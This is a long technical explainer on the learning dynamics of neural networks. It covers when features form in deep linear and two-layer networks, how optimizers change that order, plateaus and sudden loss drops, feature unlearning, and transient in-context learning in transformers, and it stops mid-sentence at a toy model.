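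With ordinary random weights, training time kept growing with depth. A product of many random matrices amplifies a few patterns and shrinks most of the others almost to nothing, so most modes start with a tiny strength a₀. Random orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector, and training time didn't increase with depth when the weights started that way. How long a feature takes to form can therefore depend as much on the initial weights as on the data.

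### Other optimizers change the order

All of these times assume plain gradient descent. Large language models usually train with Adam, or more recently with Muon, and both rescale the gradient before using it. Sabanayagam and Lucey analysed idealised versions under the same alignment assumptions. For Muon the equation is

da/dt = L a^(1−1/L) × sign(s − a)

with time in units that absorb the learning rate. The size of the remaining error no longer matters, only its sign. With two matrices, a mode reaches its full strength after √s − √a₀. Starting from 0.001, the modes with s = 4, 2 and 1 finish at times 1.97, 1.38 and 0.97, so the weakest feature is complete first. The wait also stays finite as a₀ goes to zero.

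In their approximation, Adam behaves like this while gradients are large compared with a small constant in its update rule, and like gradient descent when gradients are smaller. The size of this constant, which most users treat as a numerical detail, therefore helps determine how long a feature takes to form.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that noise from small batches makes Muon learn modes one after another again. Noise in the gradient averages out in gradient descent but not in Muon, because Muon applies a nonlinear function to the noisy gradient. In the one-dimensional case, if the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign of their sum is almost random, and its average is roughly proportional to the gradient, so the size of the error affects the average update again. The rule that formation time is proportional to 1/s is therefore well established for gradient descent,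 but it can't be assumed to hold for language models.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones, and nonlinear networks in older simulations did the same. The networks first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues derived this progressive differentiation from the learning curve above.

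One study used artificial items related by a family tree. Each property starts with a value of +1 or −1 at the root and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping at each one, so items with a recent common ancestor share most of their properties. The modes of such data follow the branches of the tree. Broader distinctions have larger singular values, so a deep network learns them first, while a shallow network learns all the levels at the same time.

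The time a network takes to learn a level of the tree is roughly proportional to √(M/Δ), where M is the number of branches at that level and Δ is the extra similarity between items that share a branch there. If every branch splits into four and Δ is the same throughout, each level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above it. Each level also has four times as many modes, with singular values half as large, so learning it lowers the loss by about the same amount. The loss therefore falls by about the same amount each time the training time doubles, as in scale-free slowing, even though each feature has a definite timescale. This continues until the network has learned the finest level.

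Broad distinctions come first only when they have the larger singular values. Saxe and colleagues also constructed data in which the members of different narrow categories were so unlike each other that the narrow categories had the advantage. And some categories never form at all. If a category of Kₒ items and K_f properties lies hidden among Nₒ items and N_f properties with random noise, the network picks it out only if

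SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties scores 1.26 and is learnable. One of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71 and isn't.

### Predictions that rise and then fall

Learning features one at a time can make a prediction worse before it gets better. An example is the prediction of whether the salmon can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mode that all four items share contributes ¼, because one item in four flies. The animal mode adds another ¼, because one of the two animals flies. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon then subtracts ½. The prediction climbs towards ½ and falls back to 0, even though the training data never change. Saxe and colleagues call this an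 illusory correlation and compare it with young children's belief that worms have bones.

With the simulation's settings, the half-strength formula gives times of 0.76τ, 1.11τ and 1.83τ for the three modes, so the illusion is strongest between about 1.1τ and 1.8τ.

The total error falls throughout training. The squared error on flying, summed over the four items, starts at 1 and drops to ¾ after the first mode, ½ after the second and 0 after the third. The animal mode worsens the prediction for the salmon, but the combined improvement for the canary, the oak and the rose is larger. In a shallow network the modes stay in the same proportion to one another throughout training, so every prediction moves steadily towards its final value.

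A falling score on one question is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost a feature. In this model, the score falls because the network has learned a broad feature but not yet the finer one that corrects it. The match with child development is only qualitative, and the authors write that a linear network accounts for very little of semantic cognition.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

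The exact solution requires a linear network, squared error, whitened inputs, and small initial weights that are aligned with the modes and equally strong in both layers. It also requires gradient flow, the limit in which steps are infinitely small and free of noise. Parts of the original work and later studies have relaxed several of these conditions.

**Alignment.** Random weights are never exactly aligned, so the modes interfere with each other. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of networks that had 32 input patterns and 1,000 output properties. Linear networks with small random weights followed it closely, with some delay. So did networks with a smooth nonlinearity, though the researchers expected that agreement to depend on the task. The 2025 survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* says it isn't yet clear whether modes still form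 one after another when they all interact.

**Equal layers.** Under gradient flow, the difference c² − d² keeps its initial value, λ. Since (c² + d²)² = λ² + 4a², the general equation for two matrices is

τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) × (s − a)

With λ = 0, this is the S-shaped curve from before. If |λ| is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant and every mode approaches its final strength exponentially, on the same timescale τ/|λ|. For |λ| = 10, the three example features would all reach half strength at about 0.07τ. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the two-matrix network for any value of λ, without requiring alignment but still with whitened inputs. They show that in the simplest case, with as many inputs as outputs, a large difference between the layers makes training lazy. In nonlinear networks, however, unequal layers can speed up rich learning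 if they make the earlier layers learn faster, according to *Get rich quick* (2024).

**Whitened inputs.** If a mode's input pattern has variance δ instead of 1, and the input patterns still line up with the modes, the equation for two matrices becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − δa). The final strength is now s/δ, but the initial growth rate is still 2s/τ. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* contrasts this with a shallow network, in which the input variance sets the rate of learning. These solutions don't cover general correlations between inputs, which mix the modes.

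**Linearity** is the hardest assumption to drop, and nonlinear two-layer networks need a separate theory. Simon and colleagues note that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of the dynamics and that no unified framework has emerged.

### Every feature ends at rest

In the basic model, the strength of each mode rises to s and stays there. Near the end, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e every τ/2s, far faster than under a c/t slowdown. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, only the strongest modes ever form, one per neuron. A learned feature can't fade while the data stay the same, so the later loss of features in nonlinear networks must have another cause.

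Patterns with no support in the data (s = 0) settle much more slowly. Their strength follows τ da/dt = −2a², so it falls as a₀/(1 + 2a₀t/τ). A pattern that starts at strength 0.001 takes 500τ to halve, and all three example features are complete long before then. Traces of the random initial weights can therefore remain after the features have formed.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added the randomness of small batches to the model. The modes still formed in order of singular value, though each took longer. The noise acting on a mode peaked shortly before the network had fully learned it. This noise then died away and the mode came to rest as before, provided the training targets contained no noise. With noisy targets and a constant learning rate, the mode's strength kept fluctuating around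 its final value, with an approximately fixed distribution.

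## Why does learning alternate between plateaus and sudden drops?

In a deep linear network, the loss falls in steps because each mode forms at a time set by its singular value. This can't explain why nonlinear networks that output a single number often go through several plateaus, stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls, each followed by a sharp drop. With a single output, the correlation matrix Σ has only one row, and so only one nonzero singular value, which allows for at most one drop.

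### One hidden direction

The simplest task that produces this pattern is the single-index model. The input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the correct answer depends on it only through one hidden direction u*, a vector of length 1:

y = φ(u* · x)

A network has to find both the direction u* and the shape of the function φ. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, analysed how a wide two-layer network does so. Its output is

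f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, aᵢ is the outgoing weight of neuron i, and uᵢ is the list of its incoming weights, which always has length 1. The alignment sᵢ = uᵢ · u* measures how far the neuron has turned towards the hidden direction. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so every alignment starts at about 1/√d, close to zero.

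Any reasonable φ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which have rising degree: 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2, (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. For normally distributed inputs these polynomials are uncorrelated, so each component of φ adds its own term to the loss. In a wide network the loss is approximately

L = ½ Σₖ (φₖ − σₖ × average of aᵢsᵢᵏ)²

where φₖ and σₖ are the amounts of the degree-k polynomial in the target and in the network's nonlinear function.

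Plateaus occur because a neuron's contribution to the component of degree k is proportional to sᵏ, where s is the neuron's alignment. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 and an alignment of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the linear component, 0.01 to the quadratic one and 0.001 to the cubic one. The gradients that would strengthen the higher-degree components are small for the same reason, so the network makes little progress on them until learning the lower-degree ones has improved its neurons' alignment.

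### When each component forms

Berthier and colleagues let the outgoing weights learn faster than the incoming ones. They call the ratio of the two learning rates ε (first layer divided by second) and ask what happens when ε is small. The constant component needs no alignment, so the outgoing weights fit it within a time of order ε. For the linear component, the relevant parts of a and s follow

ε da/dt = σ₁φ₁s

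ds/dt = σ₁φ₁a

as long as the error is still large. Each variable grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially, as e^(|σ₁φ₁|t/√ε). The outgoing weight starts at order 1 and the alignment soon reaches order √ε. The loss begins to fall only when their product is of order 1, with a near ε^(−1/4) and s near ε^(1/4). Both must grow by a factor of ε^(−1/4), which takes a time of √ε ln(1/ε) / (4|σ₁φ₁|). The drop itself takes only about √ε.

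The table gives the predictions for higher degrees as well. The last two columns are for ε = 10⁻⁶, with all unknown constants set to 1.

| Component | Time at which it forms | Length of the drop | Time (ε = 10⁻⁶) | Drop (ε = 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | ε | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Linear | ¼ ε^(1/2) ln(1/ε) | ε^(1/2) | 0.0035 | 0.001 |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/3) | 0.032 | 0.010 |
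| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | ε^(1/4) | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Quartic | ε^(1/8) | ε^(1/5) | 0.18 | 0.063 |

When the network has just learned the linear component, s is about 0.03 and a is about 30 at this value of ε. The product as² is therefore only about 0.03, but the quadratic component needs it to be of order 1. The product grows faster as the alignment increases, so it rises slowly for a long time, then quickly, and stops once the error is gone. The linear component stays learned throughout, even though the weights that produce it keep changing.

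Drops are much shorter than plateaus only if ε is extremely small. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the quadratic drop lasts about a third as long as all the training before it, and even at 10⁻¹² it lasts a tenth as long. The drops also get closer together on a logarithmic time scale. The quadratic drop comes nine times as late in training as the linear one, but the quartic drop comes less than twice as late as the cubic one.

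### How solid are these predictions?

Berthier and colleagues proved that, over any fixed period, a large network in high dimensions closely follows equations that involve only the outgoing weights and the alignments. They also proved the predicted times for degree 2 and above in a simplified network, whose nonlinear function contains a single Hermite polynomial and whose weights start at the sizes that the previous drop should leave behind. They did not prove that the earlier drops of a full network leave its weights in a suitable state. For the full network, they derived the times for the constant and linear components using matched asymptotic expansions, a standard but non-rigorous way of joining approximations that hold over different periods, and they conjectured the times for higher degrees.

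Simulations of the reduced equations used ten ReLU neurons and a target with constant, linear and quadratic components. The network learned these in order of degree, in clearly separate phases at ε = 10⁻⁶. Cubic and higher components would have required a much smaller ε and runs too long to be practical. Full networks with 10 and 50 neurons behaved much like the reduced equations, and the match improved with width.

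The predicted order can also fail. If σ lacks a component that the target has, the network never learns that component. For example, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 has no odd component except the linear one, so a ReLU network of this kind, without offsets inside its neurons, can never learn a cubic component. The order also fails when the target has no constant or linear component. In some cases, the neurons lose their alignment with the hidden direction altogether and contribute nothing to the later phases.

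Plateaus don't prove that a network is learning features. Berthier and colleagues point out that a network in lazy training, where the internal features stay fixed, can also learn polynomials of rising degree with plateaus in between. However, a lazy network needs on the order of dˡ examples to learn a component of degree l. If the predicted order holds, a network that learns the hidden direction needs a number proportional to d, whatever the degree.

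### From dormant to active neurons

The single-index model has only one direction to find. *Alternating Gradient Flows* treats two-layer networks that must find several, and that start with very small weights in both layers. A neuron is dormant while its weights are so small that it barely affects the output, and active once they are of order 1. The algorithm, AGF, approximates gradient descent by repeating four steps:

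1. Compute the residual, the part of the correct answer that the active neurons don't yet produce.
2. Turn each dormant neuron towards a direction in which its output correlates better with the residual. This correlation, computed as if the neuron's weights had length 1, is its utility.
3. Add up each dormant neuron's utility over time, and activate the first neuron whose total reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher for neurons with smaller initial weights.
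4. Adjust all the active neurons together until the loss stops falling.

The loss is flat during steps 2 and 3 and drops in step 4. An active neuron can also shrink back towards zero in step 4 and become dormant again. The cycle ends when no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum.

The threshold follows from how a neuron grows. If its output is a product of two small factors, such as an incoming and an outgoing weight, its length ρ follows dρ/dt = 2Uρ, where U is the utility and the learning rate is 1. It grows exponentially and takes at least

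ln(1/ρ₀) / (2U_max)

to get from its initial length ρ₀ to 1. With ρ₀ = 0.001, a maximum utility of 0.5 gives a wait of at least 6.9, and a utility of 0.25 doubles that. With three factors, the wait grows in proportion to 1/ρ₀ instead of its logarithm, much as it does when a linear network has more than two weight matrices. As in a deep linear network, smaller initial weights lengthen the wait but not the drop.

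The weights of a dormant neuron change direction faster than they grow. In the two-factor case, the fraction of the plateau they need to finish changing direction shrinks to zero as the initial weights go to zero. A feature therefore has its direction early in the plateau but affects the output only at the end.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* compares the algorithm with training on addition modulo 20, in which 15 + 8 gives 3. The network received each number as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern, a sum of three cosine waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and had to output the pattern shifted by the sum. According to the theory, the network learns the strongest wave first, and each wave lowers the loss by its squared strength divided by 20, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to 0. The theory also gives a minimum wait before each drop, which is inversely proportional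 to the cube of the wave's strength. Halving the strength therefore makes the minimum wait eight times as long, if the dormant neurons are equally large.

A network with 18 neurons, trained by gradient descent, learned the waves in the predicted order, and its neurons divided into groups that each specialised in one frequency. AGF, started from the same initial weights, closely reproduced the timing and growth of each wave in the output. This is a demanding test of AGF, but the task is very small.

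The proof that AGF converges to gradient flow as the initial weights shrink covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. AGF applies only to two-layer networks, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists establishing such dynamics for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. AGF also leaves out the noise from small batches.

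### How the wait grows with the number of inputs

In high dimensions, a network can spend nearly all of its training finding a hidden direction in the first place. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how long this takes for a single neuron that uses the same nonlinear function as the target. They studied online training, in which every step uses one new example, so that the number of steps equals the number of examples. While the alignment s is small, it grows on average by about

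Δs ≈ c(η/d)s^(k−1)

per step, where η is the learning rate, c is a constant, and k is the information exponent. In this setting, the information exponent is the lowest degree, not counting the constant, among the target's Hermite components.

The alignment s starts at about 1/√d. If k = 1, its growth doesn't depend on s, and the search takes about d steps. If k = 2, the growth is exponential, and the search takes about d ln d steps. If k is 3 or more, the neuron learns most slowly at the start, and the search takes about (d/η) × d^((k−2)/2) steps. In that case, η must be as small as d^(−(k−2)/2) to keep noise from single examples from drowning the weak signal, which raises the total to about d^(k−1) steps.

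With 3,000 inputs, these formulas give 3,000 steps for k = 1, about 24,000 for k = 2 and 9 million for k = 3, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. A small change in the target can greatly change the number of steps. The function z³ has information exponent 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes the linear component 3z. Subtracting that component raises the exponent to 3.

Once the neuron is noticeably aligned, the remaining training takes on the order of d steps for any k. For k of at least 2, the share of training spent on the search therefore approaches 100% as d grows. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated this with 3,000 inputs. In a run of 90 million examples for z³ − 3z, neurons with random initial weights used almost all of their data on the search. Neurons that started with an alignment of 0.5 learned both this function and z² rapidly, in runs of 1.5 million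 examples.

This also explains why the times predicted by Berthier and colleagues don't depend on d. Their targets have a linear component, which quickly aligns the neurons, and this alignment helps the network learn the higher components. Something similar happens when a target has several hidden directions. In z₁ + z₁z₂, for instance, the product has degree 2, but once the network has found the direction of z₁, it only needs to find that of z₂. For such targets, called staircases, the largest jump in degree determines how long learning takes, according to the review of earlier work in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026).

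If the information exponent is 2 and the directions differ clearly in strength, the network finds them one at a time, strongest first. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) gives the wait for each as about ln(d)/λ, where λ measures how strongly the direction correlates with the target. It also notes that the criterion for which directions the network finds is different if training reuses examples or minimises something other than squared error. The information exponent therefore depends on both the task and the training method.

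### How many sudden steps make a smooth curve

The loss of a large network often falls smoothly, as a power of training time. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, showed that this is compatible with features that form suddenly. Their target is a sum of many single-index functions,

y = Σ aₚ σ(vₚ · x)

with perpendicular directions vₚ and strengths that fall off as aₚ = p^(−β), where β is greater than ½. They proved that the network learns each direction in a sharp transition. For information exponent k, the p-th direction forms after about p^β × d^(k/2−1)/η steps, and the loss then drops by an amount proportional to aₚ², or p^(−2β).

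The shape of the whole curve follows by adding up the drops that are still to come. After the network has learned p directions, the remaining loss is proportional to

Σ q^(−2β) over all q > p, which is about p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1)

Since t is proportional to p^β, p is proportional to t^(1/β), and the loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β). For β = 0.8, the loss falls as t^(−0.75), so training 16 times as long cuts it to an eighth.

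Individual steps soon become too small to see, because the p-th drop is a fraction (2β − 1)/p of the remaining loss. With β = 0.8, the hundredth feature lowers the remaining loss by 0.6%, although it forms in a sharp transition like all the others.

The same formula shows that the loss can flatten without feature formation slowing down. The number of learned directions grows as t^(1/β). For β = 1, new features form at a constant rate while the loss falls as 1/t. For β = 0.8, they form at an increasing rate, with 16 times as much training yielding 32 times as many features, but each new one matters less. Their formation slows down only when β is above 1. Features stop forming when the network runs out of neurons or directions to learn.

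Ren and colleagues checked the result by training networks of several widths on a target with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 directions and β = 0.8. The loss followed a smooth power law and then levelled off, because a network with m neurons can learn only about m directions. The loss fell slightly more steeply with computation than predicted, which they attribute to the finite size of the target.

The proof assumes perpendicular directions, normally distributed inputs and an information exponent above 2, so it doesn't apply directly to language. But *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) reports a power-law loss for quadratic neurons, whose information exponent is 2. Sharp steps also occur without gradient descent. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds that even a statistically optimal learner picks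 up features at sharp thresholds as the amount of data grows.

### What the loss can hide

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that sudden drops of suitable sizes and times can add up to any decreasing loss curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence of whether features form gradually or suddenly. To find out, researchers have to split the loss into parts.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) used a method called POLCA to look for breakthroughs that the overall loss conceals. POLCA breaks down changes in the loss by direction of movement in weight space, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. In models trained on arithmetic and on English text, they found groups with these hidden breakthroughs, many of which corresponded to recognisable skills.

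*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a related case in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. When the researchers suppressed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure, the loss declined gradually, even though the model was making a series of separate breakthroughs in predicting words from their neighbours, beginning with the longest contexts. The normal model seemed to make these breakthroughs all at once, but its checkpoints were further apart at that point, which may explain the difference.

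*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn its features during a plateau and lower its loss only much later. The result concerns polar updates, which Muon approximates. In one example, the network has learned its features by step 13, but the theorem guarantees a loss reduction of about 3% only by step 6,091. The example uses a specially chosen, very small output scale, so a delay this long may be rare in practice.

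## Can a network lose a feature it has learned?

In a deep linear network, a mode that has formed keeps its strength as long as the data stay the same. Nonlinear networks, however, can lose a feature they have learned as training continues, which is called feature unlearning. Theorists have found two ways this can happen in two-layer networks even when the data source never changes. Experimenters have also seen transformers, the type of network behind most language models, acquire an ability and then lose it.

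### Fitting the noise, losing the feature

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied the kind of two-layer network that Berthier and colleagues analysed, again with a single-index target, which depends on the input through one hidden direction. The network has m neurons, whose outgoing weights all start at the same moderate value. Each training label includes random noise, and the network trains on the same n examples repeatedly, so it can eventually memorise the noise. The number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of incoming weights, 0.3 in the main illustration. One unit of time is long enough for a neuron's weights to change noticeably, whatever the network's width.

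For wide networks, training goes through three regimes.

| Time | Training error | Test error | Average outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| t of order 1 | Falls | Falls equally | Stays of order 1 |
| 1 ≪ t ≪ m | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Grows, but stays far below √m |
| t of order m and beyond | Falls to zero | Rises | Reaches order √m |

The neurons turn towards the hidden direction in the first regime. In the third, their alignment with it shrinks to about 1/√m.

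The outgoing weights have to grow because small ones can't fit noise. A theorem Peter Bartlett published in 1996 shows that a network's capacity to match random labels is at most proportional to the average outgoing weight times √(d/n), where d is the number of inputs. Here n is proportional to md, so √(d/n) is proportional to 1/√m, and the average outgoing weight must reach order √m before the network can fit noise of a fixed size.

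With outgoing weights this large, the neurons can't stay aligned without making the output far too big. A neuron with outgoing weight a and alignment s contributes asᵏ to the degree-k component of the output. If m is 10,000, then a is about 100, and s has to be about 0.01 to keep the linear contribution near 1. The cubic contribution is then about 0.0001. The network still predicts the linear part of the target but no longer predicts the rest, and it performs about as well as a lazy network, whose features never moved.

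In one example, the target has a linear and a cubic component, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest possible test error (half the mean squared error) is 0.045, which a very wide network approaches in the first regime. Montanari and Urbani's formulas imply a final test error of roughly 0.13 to 0.15. The best time to stop training is the end of the first regime. Wider networks allow more time to stop before overfitting, which starts at a time of order m, the network's width, provided the amount of data grows with the width.

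### How firm is the prediction?

The analysis rests on a Gaussian approximation. The error on example i,

Fᵢ(θ) = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ)

is a random function of the weights θ, because the example itself is random. Montanari and Urbani replaced each of these functions by a Gaussian one, whose values at any set of weights follow a joint normal distribution, with the same mean and covariance as the original. With very many examples and inputs, training then obeys a closed set of equations, known as dynamical mean-field theory. For a network whose neurons all start alike, these involve only four quantities: the outgoing weight, the alignment, the overlap between a neuron's directions at two different times, and the overlap between two different neurons.

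The equations are exact for the Gaussian version and approximate for the real network. Montanari and Urbani solved them numerically for increasing widths and analysed the limit of infinite width. Their simulations of real networks trained by stochastic gradient descent agreed well with the theory. The networks trained on single-index data had 200 inputs.

The equations also show that the timescales separate because the outgoing weights change slowly and everything else adjusts quickly to their current value. When Montanari and Urbani fixed the outgoing weights at a given value, the errors settled close to those of a freely trained network at the time its outgoing weights reached that value.

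Their rigorous results for the original network are weaker. The outgoing weights grow at most linearly with time, so that, if the neurons' nonlinear function σ is bounded, the gap between test and training error is at most

C(a₀ + a₁t)² / √m

for some constants C, a₀ and a₁. This stays small as long as t is well below m^(1/4). For 10,000 neurons, m^(1/4) is 10, while the theory puts overfitting at times of order 10,000. The proof therefore rules out very early overfitting, but it doesn't establish that the network later unlearns its feature.

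### Unlearning on fresh data

Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, found that a network can unlearn a feature even if every training step uses new examples, so that it has nothing to memorise. Repeated noisy examples are therefore not the only cause. The study used the same kind of network and target, with a batch size that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In the limit of infinite width, all neurons share one alignment R and one outgoing weight a. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate and divided by m.

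As before, let φₖ and σₖ be the amounts of the degree-k Hermite polynomial in the target and in the network's nonlinear function. Two sums describe how the network's output relates to the target:

S(R) = Σ φₖσₖRᵏ

T(R) = Σ σₖ²R²ᵏ

When a = 1, S is the correlation between output and target, and T is the average squared output. The network then follows

dR/dt = a(1 − R²)(S′(R) − ½aT′(R))

da/dt = S(R) − aT(R)

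The noise in the data doesn't appear in these equations. Apart from a constant due to noise, the test loss is ½ Σ (φₖ − σₖaRᵏ)², and both equations move the network downhill on it. The test loss therefore falls throughout training, even while the network loses its feature. In Montanari and Urbani's case, by contrast, the test error rises.

The alignment R starts at 0 and the outgoing weight at some positive value ā. Because S(0) and T(0) are both zero, a barely moves at first, while R grows quickly until dR/dt reaches zero. This happens where

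a = 2S′(R)/T′(R)

The formula describes a curve, called the critical manifold, in the plane of R and a. After the fast phase, R and a drift slowly along this curve. Berthier and colleagues also found fast and slow phases in such networks, but they assumed that the outgoing weights were fast. Here the incoming weights turn out to be fast without any such assumption.

Whether the network keeps its feature depends on the direction of the drift. If S(R) − aT(R) is negative on the part of the curve the network has reached, a shrinks and R grows. If the expression is positive, a grows and R decays.

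Lowering the loss can require a weaker alignment when the quadratic component has opposite signs in the target and in σ. Any alignment then adds a quadratic contribution of the wrong sign, proportional to aR². With a = 10 and R = 0.1, the linear contribution aR is 1 and the unwanted aR² is 0.1. With a = 100 and R = 0.01, aR is still 1, but aR² is only 0.01. The network can therefore keep the linear part and remove most of the quadratic error by weakening its alignment while increasing a. A stronger alignment would help it learn the higher components, but these contribute almost nothing while R is small, so the gradient doesn't lead to a stronger alignment.

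Imai and colleagues give a sufficient condition for unlearning that has two parts. The first is a mismatch between σ and the target. If σ has a quadratic component, unlearning can occur if the target's quadratic component has the opposite sign, or if σ and the target share neither a quadratic nor a cubic component. The second is that ā must be large enough for the fast phase to end at a small R, on the stretch of the curve that leads towards zero. They prove that if both parts hold and the fast and slow speeds are far enough apart, R goes to 0 and a to infinity while aR approaches φ₁/σ₁, so again only the linear part of the target survives.

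### A small difference at the start

In one set of simulations, Imai and colleagues used polynomials up to degree 5, with

S(R) = R − 2R² + 6R³ + 24R⁴ + 120R⁵

T(R) = R² + 2R⁴ + 6R⁶ + 24R⁸ + 120R¹⁰

The minus sign in S comes from the mismatched quadratic component. The simulations differed only in the initial outgoing weight ā. Solving the equations gives approximately these results:

| Initial weight ā | Alignment R after the fast phase | What happens next | Final R | Final loss, without noise |
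|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | R rises | 1 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 0.10 | R creeps up, then jumps to 0.6 and keeps rising | 1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.09 | R decays | 0 | 76.0 |

With ā = 9, the fast phase takes about 0.1 units of time. For more than 100 units after that, a falls slowly from 9 to 8.4 while R hardly increases. At that point the curve bends back, the network leaves it, and R jumps to about 0.6. The loss, which had been almost flat, drops sharply, so this is another way a plateau can end suddenly.

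With ā = 10, the network looks nearly the same after the fast phase, but it then drifts the other way. The direction of drift changes at about ā = 9.3. The loss starts at 76.5, reaches 76.1 after the fast phase and then falls towards 76.0, so someone who saw only the loss could not tell that the network was losing anything. However, this network had learned little of the feature, since R never rose above 0.09, whereas Montanari and Urbani's network loses a feature that it had learned almost perfectly.

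R decays very slowly, taking about 3,000 units of time to halve from its peak. It eventually falls as t^(−1/3), so each further halving requires eight times as much training. Meanwhile, a grows as t^(1/3). The alignment gradually settles, but the outgoing weight never does. Its growth rate falls as t^(−2/3), which is slower than 1/t, so each doubling of training time changes the weight more than the previous doubling did.

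Imai and colleagues also trained real networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons for up to 10,000 steps, using 10,000-dimensional inputs and a target whose quadratic component had the wrong sign. As predicted, alignment gradually decayed and the outgoing weights grew, although the curves fluctuated. At a learning rate of 1, these runs cover only 20 and 10 units of time, respectively, so they show at most the beginning of the decay.

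In both theories, all the neurons start with the same outgoing weight and remain interchangeable. The results don't cover networks whose neurons specialise, with some fitting one component of the target and others correcting it.

### In-context learning that comes and goes

A transformer can lose in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed this. Researchers had long assumed that a model keeps the ability once it has it.

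Their transformer had 12 layers and learned to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each input contained eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the model could find them and copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

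To test for in-context learning, Singh and colleagues randomly relabelled the classes in each input as 0 or 1, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected by chance and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and so recorded only the rise. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

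Making the model deeper had no consistent effect, but using more classes or wider layers made the decline gentler. The decline also occurred with word vectors from the LLaMA language models, and it began sooner than with images. The most effective remedy was a moderate penalty on the size of the weights, which seemed to remove the decline entirely over the period tested, although too strong a penalty brought it back.

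### Strategies that compete and cooperate

The 2023 study suggested that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorisation for space in the network, but that doesn't explain why it appears at all. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated this question in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used a transformer small enough to analyse in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads each. An attention head moves information from some positions in the input to others. The task had 12,800 classes, and each input contained two labelled images and a third to label.

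The model ended up with a hybrid strategy. It remembered which label belonged to a character, but gave that label only if it appeared somewhere in the input, even next to the wrong image. The paper's term for this is "context-constrained in-weights learning", shortened here to "constrained recall". Swapping the two labels in the input showed which strategy was in control, because in-context learning then gives the swapped label and constrained recall gives the memorised one. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as control passed gradually from in-context learning to constrained recall.

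Most of the mechanism stayed the same through the change. In in-context learning, heads in the first layer attach each image to the label that follows it, and heads in the second layer find the matching image and copy its label. During the transition, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to their own, while the second-layer heads stayed almost the same. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, every checkpoint after the initial plateau behaved as it had with its original weights. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the later change of strategy didn't happen.

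The shared second layer also explains why in-context learning appears, even though constrained recall later displaces it. Constrained recall helps to build this layer, which in-context learning also uses. A model trained only on data that required in-context learning got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have carried traces of in-context learning, so they repeated the test with second layers from a model that had learned only constrained recall. These layers also helped, but only when taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Before that they were not developed enough, and after that they were presumably too specialised.

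A toy model reproduces the sequence. Four vectors a, b, c and d learn by gradient descent on the loss

(L₁ + μ) × L₂ + κ|a|²|d|²

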